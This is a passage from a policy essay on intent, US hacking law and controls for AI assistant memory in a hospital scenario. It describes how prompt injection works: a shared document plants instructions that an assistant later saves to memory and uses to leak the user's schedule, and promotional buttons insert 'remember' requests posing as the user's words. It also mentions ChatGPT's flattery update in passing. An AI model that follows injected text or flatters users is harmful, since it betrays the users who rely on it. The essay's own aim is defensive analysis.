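The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, starts from the person. Every offence it defines requires that someone acted intentionally or knowingly, as the text in the U.S. Code shows. But the intent can attach to different things, and the provisions on damage have three grades:

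- knowingly sending code or information and intentionally causing damage without authorisation, with up to ten years in prison for a first offence if it causes one of the listed harms;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage, with up to five years on the same condition;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, with up to one year.

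The third grade requires an intentional break-in but no intent to do damage. The listed harms include interfering with someone's medical diagnosis or treatment, and "damage" covers any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. Even so, none of the grades would cover the specialist. She was authorised to use the library, which rules out the second and third grades, and she never meant to damage anything, which rules out the first.

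The law considers a person's interest separately, when setting penalties. For a first offence of obtaining information through unauthorised access, the maximum sentence rises from one year to five if the purpose was commercial advantage or private financial gain. A profit motive therefore makes the crime more serious, but isn't treated as proof that a crime occurred.

The Act is difficult to apply to AI agents. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, in Cornell Policy Review, points out that Congress was concerned with humans who deliberately access systems without permission, and argues that indirect prompt injection is hard to fit into this framework. A legal scholar writing in Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI system can be a cybercrime, but accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research.

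A rule that depends on intent must also specify whose intent counts. In a 2026 case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a US appeals court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" a website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The law firm Shumaker adds that the court set no universal rule for attributing an agent's actions. Attribution matters for promotional memory buttons because the reader clicks and the assistant saves the note, but the company wrote the request.

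The Act also does not allow civil suits under its provisions over negligent software design. If the hospital wanted compensation for an assistant that gave one author too much weight, it would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

### Would "legitimate user intent" stop an open enthusiast?

In June 2026 Microsoft published five principles for the memory of AI assistants:

- establish intent and provenance (where the material came from) before saving anything;
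- enforce boundaries with software outside the model, because instructions to a model are not a reliable barrier;
- treat each retrieval from memory as a risk, and check the material again for relevance, freshness and tampering;
- give security teams a full record of changes;
- let users review, edit and delete what the assistant remembers.

In Microsoft's example, an outright attacker hides instructions in a shared document. The assistant reads them but does nothing until an unrelated conversation days later, when it saves the attacker's text to memory and begins to leak the user's schedule. All five principles would help here, but they are harder to apply to someone who hides nothing.

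The first principle allows a memory only if it reflects "legitimate user intent", suits the service's purpose and carries a record of its origin. The intent here is the user's, regardless of the contributor's motives, so the principle is a test of authority despite its wording.

The promotional button's note fails the test because the reader wanted a summary and never asked the assistant to trust the company. This failure is difficult to detect, however. Microsoft's Copilot checks whether an explicit attempt to save a memory matches what the user wanted, but the button's request arrives as the user's own message, so the check would have to detect that a link had supplied the words. Asking the reader to confirm the note separately would be simpler.

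Suppose a clinician reads the specialist's pages, finds them convincing, and tells the assistant to remember that she prefers A. The note reflects a real and legitimate wish, so the principle allows it. That is the right result when the assistant's memory serves only her, although her patients may bear the consequences. If the whole department shared the memory, one user's intent would be a poor reason to change the advice everyone receives.

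The specialist's pages are in the library, so they can reach the assistant without being stored in its memory. If the hospital applied the third principle to documents as well, the pages would pass, because they are relevant, recent and exactly as she wrote them. The requirement that material suit the service's purpose might exclude them, but only if the hospital had decided what counts as balanced advice on monitors. So the rule on user intent would not stop a contributor who openly has a stake. A record of origin would help more, provided it included her fee as well as her name.

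Information-flow control could keep that record attached. Each document carries a label, any answer that draws on the document inherits the label, and software outside the model controls how a labelled answer may be used. The hospital might require any answer based on a paid consultant's pages to show clinicians her name and fee. But labels spread, so if most of the library's authors have ties to some company, nearly every answer will carry a warning and clinicians will stop reading the warnings.

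Microsoft gives no measurements of how well its memory controls work. Restricting an agent's tools, a related control, had good results on AgentDojo, but those results don't apply to slanted advice. A label would not make the specialist's pages more balanced.

### Matching the response to the case

Some controls work the same way whatever anyone's motive. These include records of origin, limits on saving to memory, and separation of duties, which means nobody can approve their own change. Other controls apply when someone has a stake in the outcome, such as having that person declare it, step aside from the decision, or have their work reviewed by someone without a stake. Of the responses discussed here, only sanctions should require proof of a guilty state of mind.

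| Case | Control that ignores motive | Control aimed at interest | What a serious sanction should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's guidance | Keep the author's name with the advice; test the effect | Declare the fee on the page; independent review | Proof that she knew the pages misled clinicians |
| Promotional memory button | Separate confirmation before saving | Label the promotion on the button | Proof of knowing concealment |
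| Employee's edit to Grok's instructions | A second person approves every change | Step aside from instructions about the employee's own boss | Proof of knowingly bypassing approval |
| Supplier's hidden preference for A | Comparison tests by the hospital | Declare its own products; outside testing | Proof of deliberate deception, though a regulator may act on effects |
| ChatGPT's flattery update | Measure flattery before release | Give the release decision to staff whose pay doesn't depend on usage | Proof that someone knew and went ahead |

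The hospital can apply the middle columns without accusing anyone. It can ask every paid consultant to declare their interests and have a second reviewer check their guidance, including consultants whose guidance turns out to be balanced. The review matters more than the declaration, because disclosure worked poorly in the coin-jar experiment.

Recklessness, the middle grade in the American law, suggests how to treat a sincere person who won't change course. The specialist can truthfully say she didn't know her pages moved recommendations by 21 points until the hospital shows her the result of its comparison and the list of patients with incompatible pumps. If she then bypasses the review and puts the same pages back, the hospital has grounds to discipline her without proving that she meant to harm any patient.
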